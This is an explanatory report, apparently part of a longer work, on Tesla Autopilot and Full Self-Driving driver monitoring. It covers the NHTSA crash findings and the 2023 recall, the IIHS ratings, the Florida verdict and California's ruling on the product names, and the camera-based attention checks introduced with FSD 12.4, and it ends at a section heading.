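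A threshold of 10,000 miles can be defended, since the drivers in the MIT study seem to have learned from experience where Autopilot was weak. But experience can also make drivers complacent, and mileage alone doesn't show which effect is stronger in a given driver. The option did not reach ordinary owners that January, and most torque checks stayed until version 12.4.

### What NHTSA found in the crash files

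NHTSA had opened an investigation in August 2021, after eleven reports of Teslas on Autopilot hitting emergency vehicles that had stopped at earlier accidents. By June 2022 it had revised its list to 16 such crashes and upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, EA22-002. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) explains the upgrade. In crashes with video, the scene ahead would have been visible for an average of eight seconds. Autopilot gave up control less than one second before impact on average, too late for a driver to do much.

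Eleven of these crashes had detailed data. In all eleven, the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel leading up to the crash, and no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. Nine drivers had received no reminder before the final minute, and four had received none since they last switched Autopilot on. NHTSA concluded that drivers might well be complying with the monitoring as Tesla had designed it. Fortune (2022) pointed out that compliance didn't ensure that they were paying attention.

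In a broader set of 43 crashes with detailed logs, 37 drivers had their hands on the wheel in the last second. Some may have grabbed it only when startled just before impact, so this is weaker evidence of how they were driving earlier. The records of the emergency-vehicle crashes are more informative because they go further back.

NHTSA closed investigation EA22-002 on 25 April 2024, after reviewing 956 crashes from January 2018 to August 2023. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports the agency's counts.

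| What NHTSA found | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 |
| The car lost its grip, for example on a wet road | 145 |
| The driver cancelled Autosteer, apparently by accident | 111 |
| FSD Beta was in use | 75 |
| Other (another driver at fault, too little data, Autopilot not fully on, and so on) | 414 |

The agency based its findings on the 467 crashes in the top three rows, which exclude FSD Beta's 75 crashes, one of them fatal. FSD Beta relied on much the same checks at the time, but EA22-002 is evidence about Autopilot, and applying it to FSD requires a further inference.

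The 211 frontal crashes killed 14 people and injured 49. For 109 of them, NHTSA could work out how long the hazard would have been visible to an engaged driver:

| Hazard visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In 59 of the 109 crashes, an attentive driver would have had at least five seconds to react. A car at 65 mph covers about 145 metres in that time. Drivers in the Volvo experiment had about three seconds to react to the obstacle. The agency could reconstruct what drivers did in 135 crashes. In 82% of them, the driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all, and in 78% the same was true of steering.

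Two of its examples are from 2023. In a fatal crash in Warrenton, Virginia, a Model Y at highway speed hit the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across its path, much as in Williston seven years earlier. In North Carolina, another Model Y at highway speed hit and seriously injured a child who was getting off a school bus. NHTSA judged that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the truck, and to avoid the child or at least make the impact less severe.

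NHTSA's explanation was that these drivers were not sufficiently engaged, even though they had met Tesla's criteria for engagement. That is probably right for many of them, but the measurements don't rule out another explanation. A hazard becomes visible before it is clear that the car will not brake for it. A driver could have watched a parked fire engine for eight seconds, expecting the car to slow down, as several Volvo participants did with the garbage bag, and the logs would show the same late braking as for an inattentive driver.

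NHTSA examined 55 of the accidental cancellations in detail. In 43 of them, the crash came less than five seconds after the driver's pull on the wheel switched Autosteer off. NHTSA did not report how many of these drivers were responding to a reminder, but the wheel check seems likely to cause some crashes of this kind, because it has drivers tug the wheel and Autosteer switches off if they tug too hard. Other carmakers' systems that the agency tested let the driver steer, pausing the assistance and then resuming it. Autopilot resisted the driver's hands and then switched off, which the agency thought could discourage people from taking part in the driving.

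NHTSA's closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. The agency considered Tesla an industry outlier because it combined weak driver monitoring with a system that did a lot, was easy to switch on and worked on many kinds of road. It also objected that the name "Autopilot" suggests the driver is not in control, whereas competitors used words like "assist" or "team".

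These findings don't show how often Autopilot drivers crash. NHTSA warned that Tesla didn't know either, because its cars mostly report crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and only 18% of crashes in police reports set off an airbag. The findings also don't contradict the MIT study, because drivers could catch almost every error and still have several hundred crashes like these over billions of miles.

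### What the recall changed

NHTSA presented its tentative conclusions to Tesla in meetings from October to early December 2023. On 12 December Tesla filed recall 23V-838, which covered 2,031,220 vehicles, nearly every Tesla on US roads. Tesla stated in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) that Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse", but that it disagreed with the agency's analysis and was acting to resolve the investigation. It also told owners, in *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer*, that it had issued the recall voluntarily, which is accurate in the sense that NHTSA had not ordered it.

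The remedy was a software update, so no car had to visit a workshop. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) divides the update into five items.

| Problem | Change in the car |
|---|---|
| Drivers cancel Autosteer without realising | An optional setting starts Autopilot with one pull of the stalk; steering overrides then cancel the cruise control too, so the car slows noticeably |
| Drivers use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks when the car approaches traffic controls, such as lights |
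| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot is on | More monitoring just after activation |
| Drivers stop paying attention later in the trip | A one-week suspension after three or five forced disengagements, depending on whether the cabin camera is available |
| Reminders are easy to overlook | Larger text, higher on the screen (Model 3 and Model Y only) |

The suspension is the same penalty that FSD Beta testers already knew as a strikeout. A reminder may get a driver's eyes back on the road within seconds, while the threat of losing Autopilot for a week gives drivers a reason to avoid reminders altogether. Some will do that by paying attention, and others by learning exactly what the car measures.

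The recall update added no sensor, so cars without a cabin camera still monitored drivers only through the steering wheel. It also left Autopilot available on roads that Tesla hadn't designed it for, although the NTSB had asked in 2017 for its use to be restricted to suitable conditions. The update instead supervised drivers more closely near traffic lights.

Tesla distributed the update quickly, and 2,007,492 of the cars (98.8%) had it by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

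### Why NHTSA questioned the remedy

On the day it closed EA22-002, NHTSA opened RQ24009, an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. One reason, according to its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), was that cars with the update had already been in 20 crashes of the same types as before: nine frontal collisions, six crashes involving a loss of grip and five involving an accidental override. The agency had recorded no injuries in these crashes.

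The update did not end the problem, since there were still twenty crashes in about four months, in a fleet that may have approached two million cars. The crash count alone can't establish whether the update reduced the problem, because that would require knowing how many miles were driven with and without it.

In a laboratory test with the cabin camera covered, NHTSA found no difference in when the warnings began between the software before and after the recall. The recall may have made monitoring stricter for drivers the camera could see, but it does not seem to have changed when the warnings began for those who covered the camera.

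NHTSA also objected to the single-pull setting, which was the recall's remedy for accidental overrides. The setting was off by default in cars already on the road when they got the update, so owners had to turn it on in a menu, and they could turn it off again, even while driving. Tesla had since changed the sensitivity of the extra monitoring after activation, and NHTSA asked why, but did not state in its letter whether the change made the monitoring stricter or more lenient. Tesla had also released separate updates for skidding on wet roads and for high-speed crashes in turn lanes without making them part of the recall.

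In Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*, Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, accused Tesla of trying the "least possible remedy" to see what it could get away with. The public documents can't establish whether that was Tesla's motive. Tesla would also have had little reason to offer more than it had to if it believed its drivers were already safer with Autopilot on.

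In its May 2024 letter, NHTSA asked for miles driven per week with and without the remedy, hands-on-wheel warnings per week, and each car's strikes and suspensions. These figures would be the most useful for checking whether warnings became more frequent after the update and whether drivers then adapted.

The public has not seen Tesla's answers. According to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024), the first batch arrived on 1 July 2024 and has no public version because Tesla requested confidentiality for all of it. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for RQ24009-01* (2024) moved the deadline for the remaining answers to 28 August. That memo appears to be the last public step, and there is no sign that NHTSA has since closed the query or demanded a further remedy.

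RQ24009's definition of the system under investigation also excludes FSD. The newer federal inquiries into FSD, which CNA mentions in *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers*, are separate cases.

### The IIHS safeguard ratings

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, published its first ratings of such safeguards in March 2024. It left aside how well the cars drove and rated only what they did to keep their drivers involved. To earn a "good" rating, a system had to meet these criteria:

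- It monitors both where the driver is looking and where their hands are.
- Its alerts escalate quickly and use more than one channel, such as sound and vibration.
- If the driver doesn't respond, it slows the car, calls for help and stays off for the rest of the drive.
- The driver starts or confirms every lane change.
- After a long stop, or if the driver is looking away, the car does not set off again by itself.
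- The driver can steer without switching lane centring off.
- It does not work with the seat belt undone, or with emergency braking or lane-departure prevention switched off.

IIHS rated 14 systems, and none was "good". One from Lexus was "acceptable", one each from General Motors and Nissan were "marginal", and the other 11, including both of Tesla's, Autopilot and FSD Beta, were "poor". The tests used Tesla software from before the recall, so the ratings don't reflect the recall's changes.

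NHTSA could consider Tesla an outlier even though 11 of the 14 ratings were "poor", because it objected to the combination of a weak driver monitor and a system that would operate on almost any road with lane markings. A weak monitor does less harm in a car that only keeps its lane on a motorway and lets the driver steer along with it. The ratings also judge design against expert opinion about what should keep drivers attentive. They are not based on crash rates, so a "poor" system could in principle have a good safety record.

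Some of the criteria would also be hard for FSD to meet even with stricter camera monitoring, because Tesla has chosen to let the car change lanes and move off from traffic lights by itself. IIHS wants the driver to take part in such decisions, on the theory that people who do part of the driving pay more attention to the rest.

### Tesla's defence and the Florida verdict

Tesla has responded that the driver is in charge. Its standing position, as summarized by Insurance Journal (2024), is that Autopilot does not make a car self-driving and is for fully attentive drivers who have their hands on the wheel and are ready to take over. Tesla also argues that Autopilot saves lives. In a December 2023 statement on X, it said that not making such systems more widely available was "morally indefensible", given data it regarded as incontrovertible. The company's quarterly figures showed several times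 as many miles per crash with Autopilot on as with it off.

The figures count only crashes that set off airbags or similar devices. The same rule applies whether Autopilot is on or off, so it shouldn't distort that comparison much, but it does make Tesla look better against national statistics that include milder crashes. The larger problem is that people mostly used Autopilot on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile. Autopilot may still have made its average user safer. That would be consistent with what NHTSA found, since a feature can prevent crashes overall even if its driver monitoring fails to prevent some avoidable ones.

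A jury in Miami had to decide between these views of responsibility. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S through the Florida Keys with Autopilot on. He bent down to pick up his phone, and the car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. These facts come from 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese summary of Electrek's reporting.

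In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It awarded about $43 million in compensation for that share and $200 million in punitive damages, about $243 million in total.

Tesla argued that McGee alone had caused the crash. He was speeding, his eyes were off the road, and his foot was on the accelerator, which overrides Autopilot's speed control, so the car would not brake by itself. Tesla also said that no car made in 2019 or today would have prevented the crash, and that McGee had accepted responsibility from the start. The accelerator is a strong point in Tesla's defence because it makes the case unlike most of those in NHTSA's files, where the driver had left both speed and steering to the car.

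Evidently the jurors agreed that McGee was mainly to blame, but they did not think this cleared Tesla. NHTSA had made a similar point in 2022, writing that a driver's misuse does not rule out a defect, particularly if the manufacturer could have foreseen the misuse. It is very easy to foresee that people will reach for a phone when the car seems to be handling the driving.

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The attorneys general of those three states filed a brief supporting Tesla in July 2026, arguing that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation. If the court does not reverse the verdict completely, they want it to cap the punitive damages at three times the compensation. Applying that cap to Tesla's own share of the compensation would reduce the total to roughly $170 million. In August, a manufacturers' association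 argued that the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving, as Kang (2026) reported in *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*.

Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo replied in September that the jury had heard enough evidence to find that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot and that defects in the car contributed to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers disputed the argument that the verdict hurts innovation, saying that liability gives companies a reason to build safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

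The appeal was still open on 9 November 2026. That day, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reported that Tesla was again urging the judges to throw out the verdict and blaming the driver's recklessness.

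## The name change to Full Self-Driving (Supervised)

On 30 March 2024, Tesla renamed FSD Beta to Full Self-Driving (Supervised) with the release of version 12.3.3. A few weeks later, NHTSA criticised the name of Tesla's less ambitious system, "Autopilot". The software probably changed little with the new name, since Tesla North's *2024.3.10 Release Notes* (2024) lists version 12.3.3 as the fifth release of the month, and the previous one had come out two days earlier. The car still checked the driver's attention mainly through the steering wheel.

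The release notes show that "(Supervised)" was in the cars 20 months before a California ruling of December 2025, although some later news reports describe the word as Tesla's response to that ruling.

### The wording before and after

Readers can compare the new notes, in Tessie's *Version 2024.3.10* (2024), with those Tesla gave the first FSD Beta testers in October 2020.

| | FSD Beta, October 2020 | FSD (Supervised), March 2024 |
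|---|---|---|
| The software | Is in "early limited access Beta" | Can drive the car "almost anywhere" under the driver's supervision |
| Its limits | May do the wrong thing at the worst time | Does not make the vehicle autonomous |
| The driver's job | Keep hands on the wheel, pay extra attention, be ready to act immediately | Use additional caution and remain attentive |
| Complacency | "Do not become complacent" | "Do not become complacent" |

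The older text warned drivers that the software would make mistakes, which could come at a bad moment. The newer text gives the feature's legal and technical category, which a driver can accept without expecting any particular mistake. Its description of the feature also does not mention the driver's hands, although the car would still prompt a driver who let go of the wheel.

The consent screen, which new users must accept before they can turn on the feature, changed more slowly. It has an instruction not to become complacent, and during that spring's free trial it still had the old warning that the software may do the wrong thing at the worst time. A new user could therefore read both descriptions of the software on the same day.

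### What "Beta" and "Supervised" tell a driver

Software companies call a product "beta" when they release it for testing before it is finished. Drivers who see the word know to expect faults, but not what to do about them. Despite the label, Tesla recalled cars with FSD Beta in early 2023 because of how the software handled certain manoeuvres, and it sent out the fix in version 11.3.1, according to Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Improve Certain FSD Beta Driving Operations*.

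The word "Supervised" made the name clearer, because it describes the driver's task, which stays the same however much the software improves. But it doesn't indicate how often the car fails, so it doesn't help a driver judge how closely to watch. Most of the Volvo drivers who hit the obstacle had misjudged whether the car would act. A word that led them to expect faults might have helped them more than an instruction to supervise, but this is a guess, since nobody has tested it.

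The word "Supervised" also doesn't make clear who does the supervising. Most buyers will work out that the driver supervises the car, but even "assist" in a product name can leave people unsure whether the car is helping the driver or the driver is helping the car.

Dropping "Beta" also made the software seem more finished. Elon Musk had said almost a year earlier that it would leave beta with version 12, as Stumpf (2024) recalled in *Tesla Full Self-Driving Comes Out Of Beta, But Must Be Supervised*. The owners' site Not a Tesla App argued that the new name reflected advances in the technology. Drivers could therefore reasonably think the software was now good enough to trust, even though Tesla had added "(Supervised)" to tell them they still had to watch it.

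The word "Supervised" also fits poorly with "Self-Driving". *"Self-Driving" Means Self-Driving* (Bryant Walker Smith, 2025) documents a broad consensus among developers and regulators that "self-driving" applies only to a system whose user need not pay attention. Smith includes Tesla's own usage in that consensus. According to Electrek (2025), California's regulator had arranged for Smith, a law professor, to be an expert witness against Tesla, so he has taken a side in the dispute.

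### New users in the same weeks

Tesla released version 12.3.3 with a free one-month trial for every capable car in North America. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla drops 'Beta' tag for Full Self-Driving software, launches 'FSD (Supervised)'* contrasts this with October 2020, when the company had given access to only a handful of testers. In April Tesla cut the US subscription price from $199 to $99 a month and the purchase price from $12,000 to $8,000.

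The update spread unevenly. By 6 April, 5,473 of the 19,855 cars that reported to the tracking site TeslaFi had it, and many owners were complaining that their trial had not arrived, according to Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD (Supervised) v12.3.3 goes wide release* (2024). Owners who sign up to a tracking site are probably keener than most, so these numbers are weak evidence about the whole fleet.

The free trial brought in drivers who might have read nothing about the system beyond its name and the consent screen. The testers of 2021 had earned their access with a high Safety Score, and later users had at least paid for it. Trial users also had none of the experience from which drivers in the MIT study seem to have learned where Autopilot was weak.

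### Do names change what people think they may do?

The best-known evidence comes from a telephone survey that IIHS ran in 2018 and published in 2019. Interviewers read each of the 2,005 drivers two of five system names, picked at random and without the brand: Autopilot, Traffic Jam Assist, Super Cruise, Driving Assistant Plus and ProPILOT Assist. For each name, they asked the driver whether certain behaviours would be safe while the system was on.

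Survey respondents gave the most permissive answers about "Autopilot" for every behaviour, and their answers differed less among the other four names, according to the research paper *What's in a name*. Car Throttle's *Using Names Like 'Autopilot' For Assistance Systems Is Misleading, Survey Suggests* reports that 48% thought it was safe to take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot, compared with 33% for ProPILOT Assist and 21% for Traffic Jam Assist. About 800 people answered for each name, so gaps of that size are not due to chance. General Motors' Super Cruise was the only one of the five systems designed for hands-free driving, yet more people thought it was safe to let go of the wheel with Autopilot.

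Far fewer people thought they could safely nap with the system on. The share was 6% for Autopilot and 3% for the other systems, according to InsideEVs' *IIHS*.

The survey measured first impressions. Few respondents had ever driven a car with such a system, and none had just clicked through a warning. The survey does show that a name alone can change what people unfamiliar with a system believe about it, which matters most for people like the free-trial users.

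A study by the AAA Foundation (2020), a road-safety research charity, came closer to real use. It gave a small sample of 90 people brief training on a real driver-assistance system. Half learned about it as "AutonoDrive", in material that stressed its capabilities and convenience. The other half learned about it as "DriveAssist", in material that stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility. In the first group, 42% (19 people) said the name made it sound as if the car could drive itself, compared with 11% (five people) in the second.

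Because the AAA Foundation's experiment changed the description along with the name, it can't isolate the effect of the name. But changing both may better reflect how people learn about a product, since companies seldom give a product a bold name and a modest description.

IIHS later surveyed about 600 owners who regularly used Super Cruise, ProPILOT Assist or Autopilot, roughly 200 for each. *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* reports that 53% of Super Cruise users said they were comfortable treating their car as self-driving, compared with 42% for Autopilot and 12% for ProPILOT Assist. Autopilot did not come first this time, which suggests that the name is not decisive. Owners may be influenced more by what the car lets them do from day to day, such as driving hands-free. Cadillac and Tesla buyers may also be different kinds of people.

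None of these studies included "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Ipsos (2025) did, in research published by the British government on public understanding of automation terms. It covered what people think "Full Self-Driving" can do and treated "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" separately, which makes it the most direct study of the added word. However, it studied public understanding of the term, not whether the word makes owners more watchful. Testing that would require comparing drivers who use identical software under the two names, and Tesla's renaming did not provide such a comparison because it applied to everyone at once.

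### California's case against the names

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses the companies that build and sell cars in the state, began investigating Tesla's marketing in 2021 and filed its first formal charges in July 2022. The DMV's *Accusation* (2022) objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and to a line on Tesla's website about trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". It also cited a passage in which the car would check the owner's calendar and drive to the next appointment without being told.

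In June 2022, a disclaimer on Tesla's website stated that the features "require active driver supervision and do not make the vehicle autonomous". The DMV responded that the disclaimer contradicted the names and claims it accompanied, and so did not cure the violation. Tesla renamed the system Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in 2024, in effect moving the disclaimer's reference to supervision into the name.

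Tesla argued early on that the DMV had implicitly approved the names by tolerating them for years, and that free speech protected them (Los Angeles Times, *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations*, 2023). In June 2024, the judge refused to dismiss the case but did not decide who was right (Claims Journal, *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV*, 2024). A five-day hearing followed in July 2025.

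The judge ruled against Tesla that November. Electrek's *FSD false advertising case* quotes the reasoning. The judge found "Autopilot" ambiguous rather than plainly false, because it could lead a reasonable person to think the car did not need their constant attention, but called "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". Tesla had argued that no reasonable person would take "Full Self-Driving" literally, and that its line about trips with no action required was a statement about the future. The judge rejected the second argument because Tesla had written the line in the present tense. The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days, but ordered no refunds because nobody had put a figure on buyers' losses.

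On 16 December 2025 the California DMV adopted the findings and softened the penalty. It permanently stayed the suspension of Tesla's manufacturing licence and gave the company 60 days to address its use of the name "Autopilot" before it would suspend the dealer licence, according to *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), though some newspapers reported 90 days. The DMV asked for no further change to the name "Full Self-Driving", noting that Tesla had already switched to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

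That is hard to reconcile with the DMV's 2022 position that a disclaimer could not correct a misleading name, since the words "Full Self-Driving" are still there. The DMV could reply that people can miss a disclaimer at the bottom of a web page, while a qualifier in the name appears wherever the name does. That is a fair distinction as long as people use the full name, but most owners just say "FSD" in conversation.

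Tesla complied by ending sales of Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada in January 2026 and by dropping the word from its California marketing. The California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed on 17 February that there would be no suspension. In Europe, Tesla now calls the system Tesla Assisted Driving.

### Tesla's defence, and the suit to clear its name

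Four days before that announcement, Tesla had sued the DMV in Los Angeles County Superior Court. Tesla wants the court to vacate the order, Konnath (2026) reports in *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*. Tesla mainly argues that its customers knew what they were getting. In the filing, which Petrow-Cohen (2026) quotes in *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators*, Tesla wrote that nobody could buy or use either feature without seeing "clear and repeated statements that they do not make the vehicle autonomous".

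Much of this is factually correct. Owners see the warning in the release notes, on the consent screen and in the manual, and they get reminders while driving. It would be difficult to use FSD (Supervised) for a week without learning that Tesla wants the driver to pay attention. The IIHS telephone survey isn't evidence against this, because its respondents had seen none of these warnings.

Tesla also says the DMV never proved that consumers were confused about whether the cars were safe to drive without a human at the wheel, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*. Most people probably aren't confused about that, but the survey answers suggest they are more likely to make the milder mistake of thinking the driver can pay less attention. Eight times as many people would take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot as would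 take a nap, and a driver can know that somebody has to sit at the wheel and still think texting is fine.

Tesla's own evidence on this point was mixed. Electrek, a persistent critic of the company's self-driving claims, reports that a polling expert Tesla hired for the case found that the names left roughly a third of buyers at least partly confused about what the systems could do. Most buyers were not confused, but a third is still a large number of drivers for a safety regulator.

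A driver who has understood every warning may still stop watching the road closely. Of the 76 Volvo participants who had received explicit instructions about the car's limits, 21 hit the obstacle after the car had driven well for half an hour. A better name can correct what a buyer believes on the first day. But if this result carries over to public roads, months of good trips will have more effect on how closely the owner watches the road than the name the two sides in California are arguing about.

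The DMV has said it will defend its decision, and Tesla's suit still appears to be pending. Tesla has had some success elsewhere. On 16 October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let California customers sue as a class over the self-driving claims, though the underlying lawsuit continues (Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026)). Two weeks later a court in Seoul rejected refund claims by 88 owners. It found that the Full Self-Driving option did not include a promise of driving without human intervention, and that buyers knew some functions could take a long time to arrive (The Straits Times' *Seoul court dismisses lawsuit by Tesla owners seeking refunds*). The Seoul ruling doesn't directly conflict with the California judge's, because the Seoul court was deciding what Tesla owed under a sales contract, while the California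 judge was deciding what an advertisement would lead a reasonable person to believe.

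## FSD 12.4 and the move to camera-based attention monitoring, 2024

By spring 2024, Tesla had been using cabin cameras to check drivers' attention for three years, but its cars still relied mainly on steering-wheel checks. FSD version 12.4 made the camera the main check and the wheel the fallback, so a driver who kept looking at the road could finish a trip without a prompt to touch the wheel.

Tesla gave version 12.4 to employees on 20 May 2024, in software update 2024.9.5. A first group of owners got version 12.4.1 on 8 June, according to Tesla North's *2024.15.5 Release Notes* (2024). Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla rolls out FSD v12.5.4 with updates to vision-based attention monitoring* describes 12.4 as an extremely limited release that Tesla eventually pulled because of software problems. Most owners therefore probably first encountered the camera check in version 12.5, later that summer.

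### When the camera replaces the wheel

In the release notes, which Tessie's *Version 2024.9.5* (2024) reproduces, Tesla sets several conditions for relying mainly on the camera. They amount to five questions:

1. Does the car have a cabin camera? The Model 3 and Model Y do, and so do newer Model S and Model X cars, according to Not Tesla App's *Update 2024.9.5 (FSD 12.4)* (2024). Older Model S and Model X cars keep the wheel check.
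2. Is the lens clear? A privacy cover or a piece of tape rules the camera out.
3. Can the camera see the driver's eyes? Sunglasses, a hat with a low brim or anything else over the eyes means no.
4. Is there enough light in the cabin?
5. Is the driver looking at the road ahead?

If all five conditions are met, the wheel prompts stop. If the car has a camera but any of the other four conditions is not met, it uses both the wheel and the camera. A driver in sunglasses would get prompts to tug the wheel, but the camera could presumably still detect a head turned towards the passenger seat. If tape covers the lens, the car uses only the wheel check.

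The fifth condition overlaps with the inattention the camera is meant to detect. Someone who turns to talk to a passenger is not watching the road, and the camera may also lose sight of their eyes. Tesla doesn't explain in the notes what determines whether the car tells this driver to look up or to tug the wheel. autoevolution took the condition to mean that the wheel prompts return.

Since version 12.4.1, a green dot on the display has shown when the cabin camera is monitoring the driver. According to Karan Singh's article *Tesla FSD V12.4.1 Goes Out*, on the owners' site Not a Tesla App, the dot appears on the instrument display behind the wheel in the Model S and Model X, and at the top left of the centre screen in the Model 3 and Model Y. When the dot is off, the driver can expect steering-wheel prompts. Drivers in sunglasses also got a message that attention monitoring was unavailable.

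When the camera detects inattention, the car displays a message to watch the road, which disappears as soon as the driver does so, even if they don't touch the wheel. This is an improvement on the wheel prompt because it requires the driver to look up, which is also the first step of a takeover. A driver can clear the wheel prompt with one hand while reading a phone.

If the driver keeps looking away, the warnings escalate and end in a strikeout, which switches FSD off for the rest of the trip. Tesla doesn't give the thresholds in seconds. It says only that the escalation depends on the "nature and frequency" of the inattention, so drivers can't know in advance how long they can look away. Tesla can also change the limit without changing the release notes.

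### How the rules changed within weeks

Update 2024.15.10 brought version 12.4.2, and Tesla rewrote the description of the camera check. Not Tesla App's *FSD (Supervised) v12.4.2* has the new text.

| | 2024.9.5 (version 12.4) | 2024.15.10 (version 12.4.2) |
|---|---|---|
| The camera's view | "Clear and continuous" | "Clear" |
| What it must see | Eyes | Eyes and arms |
| What must not cover the eyes | Sunglasses, a hat with a low brim, other objects | Sunglasses, other objects |
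| If a condition fails | A combination of wheel and camera | Mainly the wheel |
| Camera images | Stay in the car unless the owner turns on data sharing | Not mentioned |

Two of these changes probably made little difference. A hat brim that hides the eyes still counts as an object covering them. Dropping the word "continuous" suggests that a brief loss of view does not necessarily bring back the wheel prompts, but the software may already have worked that way.

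The requirement to see the driver's arms was new and stricter. Tesla didn't give a reason, but an arm out of view may be holding a phone. By mid-2026, Tesla had dropped the condition about the eyes but kept the one about the arms.

Tesla added support for sunglasses in September 2024. Singh's *Tesla FSD V12.5 to Enable Sunglasses-Friendly, Nag-Free FSD* reports that Elon Musk had promised it for version 12.5, but Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's Autopilot director, postponed it to a later point release. The notes in Not Tesla App's *FSD v12.5 has started going out to regular customers* still list it as an upcoming improvement. Tesla removed the words about sunglasses in version 12.5.4, as the text in Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD update v12.5.4 adds ASS for HW3 cars* shows.

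Tesla Oracle also claims that drivers had previously received strikeouts for wearing sunglasses. Under the published rules, sunglasses only brought back the wheel prompts, and drivers would have had to ignore those repeatedly to get a strikeout. The new text still required visible eyes, which makes sense for drivers in dark glasses only if the camera can see through the lenses. In Tessie's *Version 2025.26.7.10*, the 2025 notes for Australia and New Zealand still exclude sunglasses, so the change didn't appear everywhere.

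### How a camera estimates where a driver is looking

Tesla's release notes don't describe its method, but research on driver monitoring gives a good idea of how such systems work. Early systems used only head pose, which is how far the head is turned, tipped up or down, and tilted sideways. To estimate it, software finds points on the face, such as the tip of the nose and the corners of the eyes and mouth. It then calculates the three angles at which the same points on a standard three-dimensional head would line up with those in the picture.

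The next stage is the eyes. The software finds the iris or pupil between the corners of the eye and estimates how far the eye has turned in its socket. Roughly:

*direction of gaze = direction of the head + turn of the eyes within the head*

If a driver's head points 20 degrees to the right, towards the centre screen, and their eyes turn 20 degrees to the left, they are looking straight ahead. *A Review and Analysis of Eye-Gaze Estimation Systems* (2017) describes a low-cost system with a single camera near the steering wheel that combines facial points, head pose and gaze in this way to detect when the driver's eyes are off the road.

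Eye direction is much harder to measure than head direction because the eyes move so little in the image. If an image 1,280 pixels wide covers 1.2 metres of the cabin at the driver's distance, each pixel covers about one millimetre. The tip of the nose is perhaps 10 cm in front of the axis on which the head turns, so a 10-degree turn of the head moves it about 18 pixels. An eyeball has a radius of about 12 mm, so a 10-degree turn of the eye moves the iris only about two pixels. A one-pixel error therefore hardly affects the estimate of head direction but makes the estimate of eye direction nearly useless.

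Researchers call people who turn their heads a lot to look at things "owls". *Evaluating Driver Readiness in Conditionally Automated Vehicles from Eye-Tracking Data* (2024) reports that adding eye data to head pose does little to improve gaze estimates for these drivers. Eye data matters more for drivers who keep their heads still. A monitor that relied on head pose alone could misclassify such a driver's glance at a phone as attention to the road, and dark glasses might leave a monitor with little besides head pose to use.

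Newer systems use neural networks to predict from the camera image which area the driver is looking at, such as the road, a mirror or the lap. These can work for different drivers and despite small differences in camera position. With any method, the car also needs a rule for how long or how often the driver may look away. General Motors uses two in its Driver Attention Assist, according to GM's *How hands-free driving tech is shaping safer driving habits* (2024). One responds to a single long look away, and the other counts how many times the driver looks away in 30 seconds. The second catches someone who reads a message in short glances, each too short to trigger an alert by itself.

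Eyelid closure is mainly a sign of drowsiness. The usual measure, PERCLOS, is the percentage of time that the eyelids are almost completely closed. If a driver blinks 15 times in a minute and the eyes are shut for a tenth of a second each time, PERCLOS is 2.5%. Adding three closures of two seconds each would raise it to 12.5%. Research systems often combine PERCLOS with other signs, including how often the driver blinks and nods. *Artificial Intelligence Methods in In-Cabin Use Cases* (2021) lists a system that tracked eyelid movement using images of the eye area just 32 by 24 pixels.

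When a driver looks down at their lap, their eyelids lower, which probably looks much like closed eyes to a camera above them. Confusing the two would matter little for a warning to watch the road, since the driver isn't watching it in either case, but it would matter for judging whether the driver is falling asleep. Tesla doesn't mention eyelids or drowsiness in the 12.4 notes. Electrek has reported that Tesla has a separate Driver Drowsiness Warning, which uses the same camera.

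### What infrared light adds

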